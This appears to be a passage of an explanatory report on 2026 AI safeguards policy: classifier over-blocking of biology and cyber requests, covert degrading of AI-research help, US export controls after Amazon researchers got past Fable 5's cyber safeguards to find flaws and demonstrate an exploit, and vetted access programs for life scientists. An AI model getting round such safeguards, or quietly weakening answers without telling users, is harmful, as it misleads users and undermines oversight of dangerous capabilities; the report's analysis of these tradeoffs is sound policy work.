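Users soon complained that harmless requests set off the safeguards and that some sessions stopped mid-task, according to The Next Web's *‘Access versus catastrophe’: Anthropic reopens biology on its top model*. Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who had joined Anthropic the month before, praised the model but called its safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch".

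### False positives and missed misuse

Anthropic deliberately blocks some requests that are probably harmless, and calls this extra blocking a safety margin. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that a request must look very clearly safe to get through, and that the margin for Fable 5 was much larger than in any earlier launch. A wide margin catches more harmful requests that look almost innocent. It also makes small jailbreaks less useful, because a user who gets slightly past the boundary still reaches only material that is probably harmless.

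The numbers in this example are invented for illustration. Suppose users send a million harmless biology requests and 50 harmful ones.

| Illustrative classifier | Harmless requests blocked | Harmful requests missed |
|---|---|---|
| Very cautious setting | 900,000 | 1 |
| Same classifier, looser setting | 135,000 | 5 |
| Better classifier | 135,000 | 1 |

Loosening the setting lets through 765,000 more harmless requests and four more harmful ones. That is clearly worthwhile if the worst result of a miss is a nuisance, but it may not be if a miss has even a small chance of helping someone start an epidemic. With the fallback, people whose harmless requests are among the 900,000 still get an answer, though a weaker one. The better classifier avoids this tradeoff but takes time to build.

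Anthropic presents its August biology update as an improvement in the classifier's judgement. It retrained the classifier to notice subtler differences and verified that it would still "generally trigger" for harmful and dual-use research. The announcement gives a figure for the drop in fallbacks but none for missed misuse, so outsiders can't tell how much of the drop came from better judgement and how much from a looser setting. Anthropic published more about its cyber classifiers, which flagged essentially all the harmful examples in its coverage test for version 5.1.

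### What the published figures measure

At launch, Anthropic reported that the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5 percent of sessions on average. That figure covers all users and includes both correct blocks and false positives. It could be this low even if the safeguards blocked nearly all biology requests, because most people rarely ask about biology. For example, if 2 percent of sessions concerned biology and all of them triggered the safeguards, they would add only two percentage points to the average, but a biologist would be blocked every time they asked about biology.

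Anthropic's own tests found that the 7 August update reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85 percent across its products. In September the company described this more narrowly, as a reduction for harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine. That description fits the update better. People could now ask Fable about symptoms, lab results and schoolbook biology, and clinicians could get more help with their work, but Fable still passed requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design to Opus 5. Anthropic acknowledged that Fable was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

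Version 5.1 followed on 1 September. Anthropic claims in its summary that cyber false positives fell by 60 percent, but the detailed text describes about 60 percent fewer interventions per session in Claude Code, its programming tool, and these can include correct blocks. Part of the drop came from a rule change that lets Fable 5.1 search source code for flaws. Anthropic still blocks it from writing exploits, testing systems by attacking them, and searching compiled programs for flaws. Attackers more often lack the source code for compiled programs.

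The starting point may also have been unusually high. The US government had forced Anthropic to suspend both models, and before restoring Fable on 1 July, Anthropic added a cyber classifier that flagged more harmless coding and debugging. If the 60 percent improvement is relative to that stricter version, some of it only undid the added strictness.

Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of programming tasks, gives another estimate of how much the safeguards reduce performance for ordinary users. Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9 percent, and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8 percent with its safeguards on. The software blogger paddo pointed out in *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (2026) that the tasks were not about cybersecurity. The two models have identical weights, so the safeguards probably account for most of the gap.

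Anthropic also offers some of the less restricted model's abilities without giving customers direct access to the model. Claude Security, which scans a customer's code and suggests repairs for a person to review, runs on Mythos 5.1 and is available to all Claude Enterprise customers.

Anthropic released version 5.2 on 9 November, again as both Fable and Mythos. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) announced lower prices, output up to 30 percent faster, and expanded programs through which organisations in cybersecurity and biomedical research can apply for Mythos. *Claude Fable 5.2 brings big gains in coding and robotics* (Gangwar, 2026) stated that Mythos 5.2 does not have Fable's cyber and biology safeguards. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) more accurately described Mythos's safeguards as "more permissive", since approved users can still run into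 blocks. For professional biologists, the main change in November was a better chance of getting Mythos. Fable still had its strong biology safeguards, five months after Anthropic introduced the broad block "for the time being".

### The limits on AI research that users could not see

Anthropic also restricted help with building advanced AI models, and at first it did not plan to tell users when it did so. The restriction covered work such as designing AI chips or the systems that train large language models. Fable would answer these requests itself, but less well, rather than pass them to another model. The policy was in Fable 5's 319-page system card, and Willison's *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* drew attention to it.

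Mowshowitz's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quotes three ways Anthropic could weaken an answer: changing the user's prompt, adjusting the model's internal activity as it ran, or using a version with a small amount of extra training. Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03 percent of traffic, from fewer than 0.1 percent of organisations. The policy was therefore public, but users could not tell whether a particular answer had been weakened.

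The policy drew fierce criticism, some of it from people who usually side with Anthropic on safety. Goldman quotes Nathan Lambert, a researcher who works on open models, calling the practice "appalling". Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, said the policy strengthened the argument that AI safety was hype to justify monopolistic behaviour. Jeremy Howard, who had defended OpenAI over GPT-2, objected that Anthropic would go on using its best model for its own frontier research while sabotaging others who tried to do the same. His objection also applies to a visible limit, because blocking AI development, unlike blocking cyberattacks, protects Anthropic from competitors as well as protecting third parties.

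Anthropic reversed the policy within about two days and apologised. Flagged requests would now visibly fall back to Opus 4.8, and developers using the API would receive a reason for each refusal. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduced the company's explanation that users can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, which takes time. Anthropic said a hidden safeguard could be narrower, so it could ship one quickly and with very few false positives.

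In Anthropic's own tests of its cyber safeguards, an automated attacker learns when the system has blocked it, then tries another approach. Without that signal, attacking would be harder. Anthropic also warned that users might see more false positives while it refined the new safeguards.

But hiding the limit had a larger drawback. With a visible fallback, users can see which answers come from a weaker model, so they can use another tool or report a mistake. When the limit is hidden, a researcher whose code fails can't tell whether the model made an error or was deliberately limited. That casts doubt on all its answers in the field, including the great majority that Anthropic never touched. Hidden false positives are also hard to correct, because the people affected don't know to report them or apply for an exemption.

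Critics disagreed about whether the visible limit should remain. Willison welcomed the change but wanted Anthropic to drop the whole category. Mowshowitz thought Anthropic had legitimate reasons to keep others from using its models to build frontier systems, even if some were competitive. He considered the secrecy the serious mistake.

When Fable returned in July, many users were convinced that Anthropic had made the model worse, even though fallbacks were visible. According to paddo, an outside benchmarking group took a day to find that the weights were unchanged and that a classifier was passing the hardest tasks to Opus 4.8.

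## US government limits on Anthropic and OpenAI releases in June 2026

In June 2026 the US government twice limited who could use new AI models. On 12 June the Commerce Department barred foreigners from using Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic switched both models off worldwide. Two weeks later OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only about 20 customers, because the White House had asked it to hold the model back from the public. Companies had made earlier decisions about restricted release themselves, but officials were now shaping these decisions while still writing the rules for them.

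### The executive order of 2 June

Those rules were supposed to come from an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), which President Trump signed on 2 June. The order came weeks late because of political infighting over how strict and how mandatory the testing of new models should be, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). Trump gave three bodies 60 days, until 1 August, to set up a review process: the Treasury; the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence; and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which helps protect civilian systems.

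The agencies have to develop classified tests of AI models' cybersecurity abilities and set a threshold above which a model is a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides which models qualify, after consulting the National Cyber Director, who coordinates cybersecurity policy at the White House, and other officials. Only cyber ability counts, so giving dangerous help with pathogens would not make a model qualify. Because the tests are secret, a developer can't determine on its own whether its model is above the threshold and has to ask.

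Asking is voluntary, and so are the later steps. A developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", and can choose those partners together with officials. The public may wait longer than 30 days because the partners get the model first, as the law firm Fenwick points out in *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI*. Press reports often described the 30 days instead as a review before public release.

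Trump added that nothing in this part of the order authorises a mandatory licence or clearance for releasing a model. This stops agencies from reading a licensing power into the order, but it leaves them any power they already have under other laws, and the Commerce Department used one of those powers ten days later. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) said the review itself could also become compulsory in practice. Officials could use it to press developers for concessions, and with a classified threshold they could widen its scope without telling anyone.

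### The directive of 12 June

Anthropic released Fable 5 on Tuesday 9 June. By the end of the week, the government had learned that Amazon researchers had found a way past the model's cyber safeguards. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, called Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent about the problem, according to the press report *Anthropic Is Still at Odds With the White House* (2026). White House officials asked the NSA to help review it, and the agency replied that it believed someone could remove the safeguards.

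Accounts of the next day differ. NDTV's *Inside 24-Hour Talks That Led White House To Act* reports that Bessent, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and others spent about 24 hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model voluntarily. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told them the problem was limited and specific. David Sacks, an investor who co-leads Trump's council of science and technology advisers, later wrote that the administration had asked Amodei to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused (Fortune, 2026). In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, a source close to the company said Anthropic had received no details and had never refused to fix anything. An Anthropic source in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) said the administration gave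 the company 90 minutes to take the models down. Both sides could be describing the same conversations, since Amodei evidently thought the flaw was too small to justify a withdrawal and the officials disagreed.

Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June. News Times (2026), relaying a Bloomberg report, quotes the letter's main demand. "Until further notice", Anthropic needed an individual licence before exporting either model to any country or providing it to any "foreign person", wherever that person was.

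Lawyers call this an "is informed" letter. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export-control office, can use one to tell a single company privately that it needs a licence for a particular kind of export. Lutnick cited the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and a separate regulation on items that might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. Export law treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the US as an export to that person's home country, so the bar applied even to Anthropic's foreign employees.

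Anthropic switched both models off for everyone, although in principle it could have gone on serving Americans. The order took effect at once, and Anthropic later explained that it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. Users had lost Fable by about 10 p.m., while Anthropic's other models stayed online. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026), the company complained that the letter gave no details of the security concern and said it believed the order was a misunderstanding.

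Barring foreigners is an odd response to a flaw in a safeguard, because an American criminal could exploit the same flaw. The bar makes more sense if officials were also worried about foreign governments. Semafor's *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* reported such a worry, though it was unclear which organisation had used Mythos or how it had gained access. Officials may also have chosen export law because it was the quickest tool they had. Sources in Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) described the controls as a blunt instrument used in haste when a more precise one would have been better.

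### The return of Mythos 5 and Fable 5

The government first restored partial access to Mythos 5. On 26 June, Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that it no longer needed a licence to provide the model to the organisations on an attached list, to their foreign employees or to its own foreign employees. Anthropic described the organisations as American ones that operate and defend critical infrastructure. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time". The letter did not change the controls on Fable 5, although that model had stronger safeguards. The difference makes some sense because the government had approved the users of Mythos by name, whereas anyone could buy Fable.

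Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) reported that Lutnick lifted the licence requirement for both models on 30 June. Anthropic made Fable available again worldwide on 1 July. By then it had trained the stricter cyber classifier, which it said blocked the method in Amazon's report more than 99 percent of the time. Anthropic also said that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing body, had examined both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If that account is accurate, the department's own experts thought highly even of the old safeguards, whose weakness had led the department to act.

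Anthropic also promised to give the government earlier access to future models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, so that officials could test the models and their safeguards before a broad release. It promised to quickly report serious ways around its safeguards, assign staff to work with government testers and set aside computing power for their research. Some of this continued work that Anthropic had been doing with the government for nearly two years. Anthropic no longer needed a licence to supply Mythos 5 to its other partners, including the foreign ones, but it was still coordinating with officials over when they could have it.

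### The government-approved preview of GPT-5.6

OpenAI had been showing GPT-5.6 to officials for about a month when two White House offices, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, asked it to limit the launch. Axios described the request as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before release. A source told Axios that the government intervened because the model had "Mythos-like" capability and officials wanted to be sure the company's safeguards were adequate. On 24 June OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, discussed the model with Lutnick, who wanted to confirm that all the relevant parts of government had tested and approved it. Altman told staff about the limited release the same day, according to The Information.

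The preview began on 26 June with about 20 customers, whom OpenAI did not name. The company had expected that it might have to stagger the release, but not that the government would approve each customer, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). Altman wrote in a memo to staff that officials were approving access "customer by customer" (Quartz, 2026). OpenAI's public wording in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (OpenAI, 2026) was milder, referring to trusted partners "whose participation has been shared with the government". According to *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026), the company said that it sent names and the government gave feedback.

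OpenAI cooperated but said in the same announcement that it did not want this kind of process to become "the long-term default", because the process kept the best tools from users, businesses, cyber defenders and partners abroad. The company said it had agreed because this seemed the surest way to a broad release within weeks, while it helped the administration develop a repeatable process for later models.

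CAISI tested the model during the preview, and OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer questions. On 7 July OpenAI announced that the public launch would be on 9 July. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026) reported that the government had approved the launch, but a White House official disputed this. "No such permission is required or granted," the official said, adding that companies alone decide when and how widely to release their models.

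GPT-5.6 became generally available on 9 July in ChatGPT, OpenAI's API, its coding tool Codex and GitHub Copilot. Ordinary customers did not need government approval to use it. In ChatGPT, the most capable version, Sol, required at least the paid Plus plan, according to Notebookcheck's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 is here* (2026). In June, OpenAI had announced developer prices of $5 per million input tokens and $30 per million output tokens for Sol, and $1 and $6 for Luna, the cheapest version.

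No law required OpenAI to wait, as the White House official said, but two weeks before the preview began, OpenAI had watched the government force its main competitor's best models offline. In July the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, told a House committee that companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the route in the June order, as S&P Global (2026) reported. A company that could face such limits would find a voluntary request hard to refuse.

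### The government's reasons and the experts' objections

The government's case begins with Anthropic's own warnings. Sacks recalled that in April Amodei had come to Washington and "basically said that he had created a cyber weapon called Mythos". Two months later Anthropic was selling the same class of model to the public, with only its safeguards keeping ordinary customers from the most dangerous abilities. If those safeguards had a serious hole, waiting for a full investigation would have left it open to a very large number of users. A suspension, unlike an attack, could be reversed later.

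Alex Stamos, a former Facebook security chief who now works for the AI security company Corridor, led an open letter on 14 June asking Lutnick and Cairncross to lift the controls. It had 126 signatures from people in the cybersecurity industry when SC Media covered it, including at least 26 current or former heads of corporate security and a former NSA official responsible for AI. The signatories thought the government had misjudged the danger. They wrote that Mythos-class models were "quite good" but "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws. In their view, the reported method had only allowed Fable to review code for security problems, which other public models could also do, including GPT-5.5, Anthropic's own cheaper models and Kimi 2.7, a Chinese model with open weights.

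Stamos reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research and said he found no risk that other public models did not also pose. He told reporters that "pretty much nobody" in the industry believed the action had a factual basis, according to ABC News' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026). He also thought holding back American models was a foolish way to compete with China.

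Anthropic's tests support the experts' assessment of Amazon's report. Amazon's researchers had used Fable to find several software flaws and to write code demonstrating how to exploit one of them. Anthropic gave the same problems to weaker models. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws, and all eight models tested on the demonstration, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce it. Anthropic stood to benefit from this result, but anyone with access to Amazon's report could repeat the tests because all the models were already in public use.

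The tests show that the reported examples gave an attacker no uplift, but not whether a more determined attacker could have used the same method to unlock something worse. Anthropic called the method narrow, meaning that it unlocked one kind of behaviour rather than the full range of blocked skills, and said that nobody had yet found a universal method. On the public evidence, the experts were right about Amazon's report. The NSA reportedly believed that someone could strip away the safeguards, which sounds much more serious. That remains possible, but the government published nothing to support it.

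Anthropic also objected to the standard the government seemed to be applying. It argued that every AI company's safeguards have narrow weaknesses, so treating one such weakness as grounds for a recall would stop nearly all new releases. It began drafting a common scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners to separate minor weaknesses from serious ones. A method of bypassing safeguards would score higher if it gave users abilities they could not get from existing tools, worked for many kinds of attack, took little effort to use and was easy to find. By Anthropic's account, Amazon's discovery would score low on at least the first two criteria.

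The open letter's argument about harm to defenders was weaker. Zack Korman, a founder of the AI security company Embroidery, said that its statements "contradict each other". If the models are not uniquely good, security teams should not lose much when one disappears. The signatories could answer that a modest advantage still matters to a team with thousands of flaws to fix. But most defenders probably lost little security help on 12 June, while the few partners who had been using Mythos 5 lost more. The signatories themselves joked about how much of their work Fable's safeguards blocked, and the blocked requests went to Opus 4.8, which stayed online.

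Davi Ottenheimer, a security specialist who opposed the directive, accused some of the signatories of presenting Mythos as a threat earlier and then playing down its abilities.

The argument that comparable models were already public is weaker for GPT-5.6. OpenAI reported that Sol was competitive with Mythos Preview on one exploit-writing test while producing about a third as much text. The public could not buy Mythos Preview, and Fable was still offline. The better argument against limiting GPT-5.6 was that OpenAI had placed Sol below "Critical", a threshold for cyber danger in its safety policy. In tests on the browsers Chromium and Firefox, Sol found bugs and some of the building blocks of an attack but did not produce a complete working exploit by itself. OpenAI, which published far more about the danger than the government did, acknowledged that such tests can't cover every way of using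 a model or combining it with other tools, and gave that uncertainty as one of its reasons for a phased release.

### The two cases compared

| | Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Export-control letter from the Commerce Department | None, only a request from two White House offices |
| Evidence the government stated | A way past the safeguards, described to Anthropic orally | "Mythos-like" capability, according to an unnamed source |
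| Published criteria | None | None |
| Ways to appeal | A licence application or a lawsuit | No formal procedure |
| Duration | Fable 5: 12 June to 1 July. Mythos 5: 12 to 26 June for the first approved US organisations, longer for others | 26 June to 9 July |

The directive's legal basis may not have been sound. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (Mayer Brown, 2026) explains that the department had never before treated an AI model itself, as distinct from its weights or source code, as a controlled technology. In three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014, the department had also told companies that letting someone use software remotely is not an export if no code or technology is transferred. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that at least some legislators thought it lacked that power.

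The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that someone who sends Fable a question gets an answer but never sees the weights, the design or the code. The department could reply that a foreign laboratory might collect enough answers to train a copy. But the rule on giving technology to foreigners inside the US exempts compiled programs, even though skilled engineers can sometimes reconstruct source code from them. It is hard to see why the possibility of laborious copying should matter for Fable's answers but not for compiled programs.

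The military-intelligence regulation also fits poorly, because it concerns particular countries and Lutnick applied it to all foreigners. Mayer Brown accepted that the concern about foreign military intelligence had some factual basis, given reports of the models' offensive abilities, but found no precedent for using that concern to justify a worldwide licence requirement.

On 18 June, four House members from both parties asked Lutnick whether the department had followed the consultation and public notice that the 2018 act requires before officials control an emerging technology. They also asked for the technical evidence, the conditions for lifting the controls and the name of whoever would decide (Office of Representative Liccardo, 2026). Kessler later told the House committee that no interagency review had taken place and that an "is informed" letter did not need one. When a member asked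 whether BIS had done its own analysis, he said that this was CAISI's job. He said the decision rested on the government's evaluation of the risks and not on a phone call.

Because the directive was a formal act, it could be challenged in court. On 23 June Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada and a platform built on Fable, asked a federal court in Washington to strike it down. The company argued that the directive exceeded the government's powers under export and emergency law, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). Lutnick lifted the controls a week later.

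The voluntary arrangement was easier on OpenAI than an order would have been, but it left excluded customers with less recourse. Companies that wanted GPT-5.6 and were not among the first 20 had no order to challenge, and OpenAI could point to the government's wishes while the White House said the decision was OpenAI's. Dean Ball, the former White House adviser who had criticised Anthropic's hidden limits on AI research, told Roytburg and Nolan that the result was an "informal" licensing regime with no consistent rules. Other critics warned that officials could use such a system to favour some companies over others.

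Both limits lasted less than three weeks. Fable's customers lost a tool they were already using, without warning or a return date, while OpenAI's customers waited for a product the company expected to release within weeks. OpenAI's early briefings probably shortened the delay, since officials had known about the model for a month before the preview began. Anthropic had also worked with the government before launch, testing Fable's safeguards with officials and outside specialists for thousands of hours in total, but this did not prevent the directive.

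The open letter asked the government to write its rules with industry and academia, and to give companies "appropriate time" to fix a problem before it acts (Defense One, 2026). Instead, less information became public. Also in June, Senator Ted Budd wrote to the White House about reports that someone had told CAISI to stop publishing its model test results. He asked officials to let the centre publish as much as possible, because outside researchers and companies rely on its findings (Office of Senator Budd, 2026).

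The deadline for the framework was 1 August, but the government had not released it to the public by 9 September. That day, 28 organisations, from Americans for Prosperity to Public Citizen, asked Trump to publish its standards and procedures, even if he had to withhold some parts for security. In their letter, issued by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), they warned that sharing the framework only with the largest AI companies would put smaller developers and open-source laboratories at a disadvantage.

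## Access programs for life scientists at Anthropic and OpenAI

By July 2026 the US government had lifted its limits, and ordinary customers could use both Fable 5 and GPT-5.6. Professional biologists still got little use from Fable because Anthropic's own safeguards passed most of their questions to a weaker model. Both companies now run access programs for these users, in which research organisations apply, go through vetting and receive a model suited to their work. Anthropic lifts safeguards from its general-purpose model. OpenAI also has a program for its general models, and it built a separate life sciences model with restricted access.

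### From exemptions to programs

The practice goes back to May 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), its stricter standards for models that might help someone make a biological or similar weapon. Safety classifiers blocked dangerous biology requests, but Anthropic could exempt users its staff had vetted manually. The classifiers covered only a narrow set of questions about weapons, so few legitimate researchers needed an exemption, and manual vetting was probably enough.

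OpenAI followed with a program for institutions, described on its help page *Life Science Research Special Access Program*. The page refers to the July 2025 system card for ChatGPT's agent, so the program probably dates from that summer. The program offers "a less restricted version of our services" to selected institutions that already have a service agreement with OpenAI. The company considers their biosafety and security controls, among other things. It acknowledges on the page that its standard safeguards can create "high friction" for some researchers doing beneficial work.

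Anthropic's broad block of June 2026 meant that people studying how a virus enters cells, or designing a protein for a new drug, now needed an exemption to use the company's best model. The August classifier update did not change this for professional biologists, but Anthropic promised to give them access through "trusted access pathways".

Later that month Anthropic offered scientists around the world 10,000 one-year subscriptions. Anthropic's *Expanding our support for scientists* (2026) lists standard seats as free and seats with five times the usage limit at $15 a month. The company was also giving researchers free credits, most of which had so far gone to the biological sciences. The subsidised seats did not lift any safeguards, so a virologist with a free seat could still have the most important questions sent to an older model.

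When Anthropic released version 5.1 on 1 September, it said it had set up a biology access program, developed with the US government, and expected to open enrolment to scientists soon.

### Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program

Anthropic announced the Life Sciences Verification Program later in September, in *Introducing the Life Sciences Verification Program*. The program has two kinds of approval. Anthropic approves a team for standard use, and the team must renew that approval every year. For high-risk use, Anthropic approves a single project for six months at a time and removes the biology blocks for that project.

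The two kinds of approval suit different work. A team's questions vary from day to day, and a researcher who had to justify each line of enquiry in advance would soon go back to a weaker model without restrictions. Removing all the blocks makes a mistaken approval far more harmful, so it makes sense to tie permission to a stated purpose. A reviewer can check requests much more easily when they know the project concerns a vaccine against one virus than when they know only that the users are virologists.

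Project approval also means more paperwork. Over a three-year research grant, a team with standard use would renew twice. A project with high-risk use would renew five times, so a laboratory with three such projects would renew 15 times. But universities are used to this kind of review, since their biosafety committees already approve risky experiments project by project.

The program has become more open to applicants since September, though the way in is still less direct than for cybersecurity. IntuitionLabs, a software vendor that serves drug companies, described the program as invite-only when version 5.1 was current. With version 5.2, in November, Anthropic began telling life scientists that they could apply. Organisations can also leave their details on Anthropic's sign-up page, *Claude Mythos access*, and the company will contact those that may be eligible. The October cyber tiers,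 by contrast, came with target decision times and limits on the number of approved users.

How much a researcher gains from approval depends on the field. Anthropic tested Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on Terminal-Bench-Science, a set of research tasks that a model carries out by itself on a computer. Fable scored 74.6 percent with its safeguards on, and Mythos scored 75.3 percent. Anthropic attributes the 0.7-point gap to tasks on which the safeguards intervene. A scientist whose work resembles these tasks would gain little from approval.

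For protein designers, however, having the safeguards lifted probably matters more than having the newest model. In a test of designing proteins from scratch to attach to a chosen target, a common first step towards a drug, Mythos 5.2 scored 85.1 percent and Mythos 5.1 scored 79.1 percent. The cheaper Claude Opus 5.5 scored 82.6 percent, but only with its safeguards off. Without safeguards, all three models are within six points of each other. Anthropic gives no score for Fable 5.2.

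By default, Anthropic's 30-day data retention rule also applies to approved users. This is a problem for drug companies, whose unpublished molecules may be their most valuable property, and for hospitals with patient records. Some customers have a "zero data retention" agreement, under which Anthropic stores none of their requests. The planned replacement for the 30-day rule would be compatible with these agreements. Until it is ready, Anthropic lets eligible customers in the cyber program keep an existing zero-retention agreement when they use Mythos 5.2, but it does not extend this exception to the life sciences program.

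### GPT-Rosalind

OpenAI announced GPT-Rosalind on 16 April 2026, nine days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. GPT-Rosalind is the first in a series of models for biology, drug discovery and the research that turns laboratory findings into treatments. OpenAI at first limited access to qualified enterprise customers in the United States, according to its *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research* (2026) noted researchers' warnings that AI models trained on biological data could help someone design a dangerous pathogen. More than 100 scientists had called for tighter controls on such data.

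OpenAI judges applicants on three principles. An organisation must do legitimate research with a clear public benefit, have governance and compliance controls that prevent misuse, and restrict the model to approved users in a secure environment. The request form's examples of public benefit are advancing biomedical science, improving public health and strengthening biodefence. An organisation that OpenAI turned down during the preview might still be eligible later.

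The evidence is mixed on whether GPT-Rosalind is much better than a general model. On LABBench2, which tests research tasks such as searching databases and designing protocols, it beat OpenAI's general model GPT-5.4 on 6 of 11 tasks. It improved most at planning molecular cloning, the copying and joining of pieces of DNA, where it had to design the DNA and enzymes for the whole procedure. Cloning is routine in almost every molecular biology laboratory, but someone altering a pathogen would also need this skill.

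OpenAI also worked with Dyno Therapeutics, a gene therapy company, to test GPT-Rosalind on unpublished RNA sequences, which the model could not have seen in training. They compared its results with 57 earlier scores from human experts. The model ranked above the 95th percentile at predicting what a sequence does and around the 84th at writing new sequences. These ranks use the best of the model's ten submissions, which inflates them unless the experts also had several tries.

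OpenAI also released a free plugin that day, open to everyone, that connects its general models to more than 50 biological databases and tools. Researchers without approval can use it to look up protein structures, search for similar sequences and review the literature. The access restriction in effect covers the model's biological reasoning but not the tools around it.

OpenAI then widened access to GPT-Rosalind in two steps. In May it launched Rosalind Biodefense and offered US federal agencies early access (Buntz, 2026, *OpenAI launches Rosalind Biodefense, offers federal agencies early access*). Under this initiative, OpenAI pays for trusted developers to use the model when they are building tools to prepare for a biological threat (OpenAI, *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense*). On 11 September, after foreign laboratories had waited almost five months, the company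 ended the research preview and opened GPT-Rosalind to eligible organisations worldwide. The release is still restricted, since every organisation has to qualify. Approved organisations also receive later models in the series.

### The terms for OpenAI's general models

Organisations that don't need GPT-Rosalind can apply for a lower tier, which covers biology work on OpenAI's general models. The contract that customers accept is part of the application form, *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*, and is unusually specific about their obligations.

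OpenAI requires applicants to prove their identity, their affiliation and their authority to apply on their organisation's behalf. The research must fit the organisation's mission. Permitted work includes developing vaccines, treatments and diagnostics, analysing genomes, supervised teaching, and investors' due diligence on biotechnology companies. Agricultural research is not listed, though the wording could allow it. Customers may do only the work described in their approved application and must tell OpenAI about any material change.

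Much of the form concerns risks from the customer's own staff. The customer has to confirm that it has a policy on misconduct and a way to report it, such as an anonymous channel. It also needs basic controls against misuse by employees. OpenAI's examples are regular reviews of who has access, background checks where appropriate, and dividing sensitive duties so that no one person controls them all. A named person must watch for insider threats and oversee use of the program. The customer must tell OpenAI within 24 hours if it suspects that someone has misused its access or got in without permission.

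This emphasis is sensible. Once OpenAI has confirmed that a university is real, the main remaining danger is one person inside it, or someone with that person's password. Colleagues are better placed than an AI company to notice that a researcher is working on something odd.

However, customers mostly supply this evidence by ticking boxes. OpenAI can ask for documents before approval and at any time afterwards, and a false answer is a serious breach of contract. This should deter an organisation with a reputation and assets to lose, but it would do less to deter someone who set up a company to get access. In that case, OpenAI would depend on checking the documents properly and on monitoring.

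The contract strongly favours OpenAI in a dispute. The company can suspend or end access at its sole discretion, without a refund, and can change the terms by posting a new version. The customer must cover OpenAI's costs if someone uses the customer's login in breach of the terms and a third party sues, unless the customer is a government body legally barred from agreeing to this. The terms contain no appeal procedure. They also set no renewal date, so an approval lasts until one side ends it, whereas Anthropic's approvals expire.

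| | Anthropic: standard use | Anthropic: high-risk use | OpenAI: general models | OpenAI: GPT-Rosalind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eligibility | Vetted life science organisations | Vetted life science organisations with a specific project | Organisations whose biology research fits their mission | Organisations worldwide whose research has a clear public benefit |
| Evidence required | Vetting of the organisation | Vetting of the organisation, for one project | Proof of identity and authority, confirmation of insider controls | Governance, compliance and security controls |
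| Scope | One team | One project, with biology blocks removed | Work described in the application | Approved users in a secure environment |
| Monitoring | Data kept for 30 days by default | Data kept for 30 days by default | Customer names an overseer and reports misuse within 24 hours | Customer manages access and prevents misuse |
| Renewal and revocation | Lapses after a year unless renewed | Lapses after six months unless renewed | No renewal date, but OpenAI can end access at its discretion | Approval carries over to later Rosalind models |

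Google DeepMind does not appear to have a public program of this kind for its Gemini models. Its closest equivalent is AlphaFold 3, a specialised model that predicts the structures of proteins and other molecules. Academics have been able to request its weights for non-commercial use since November 2024. Google DeepMind decides who gets them, but the main condition protects its commercial interests, and it can't monitor what researchers do with the model on their own computers. Google has also let selected research organisations test its AI co-scientist, a system that proposes hypotheses, but as early access to a new product rather than an exemption from safeguards.

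### Two hypothetical applicants

Suppose a group of 25 people at a large American university is developing a vaccine against a mosquito-borne virus. The group wants a model to help it redesign one of the virus's surface proteins and solve problems with growing a weakened strain.

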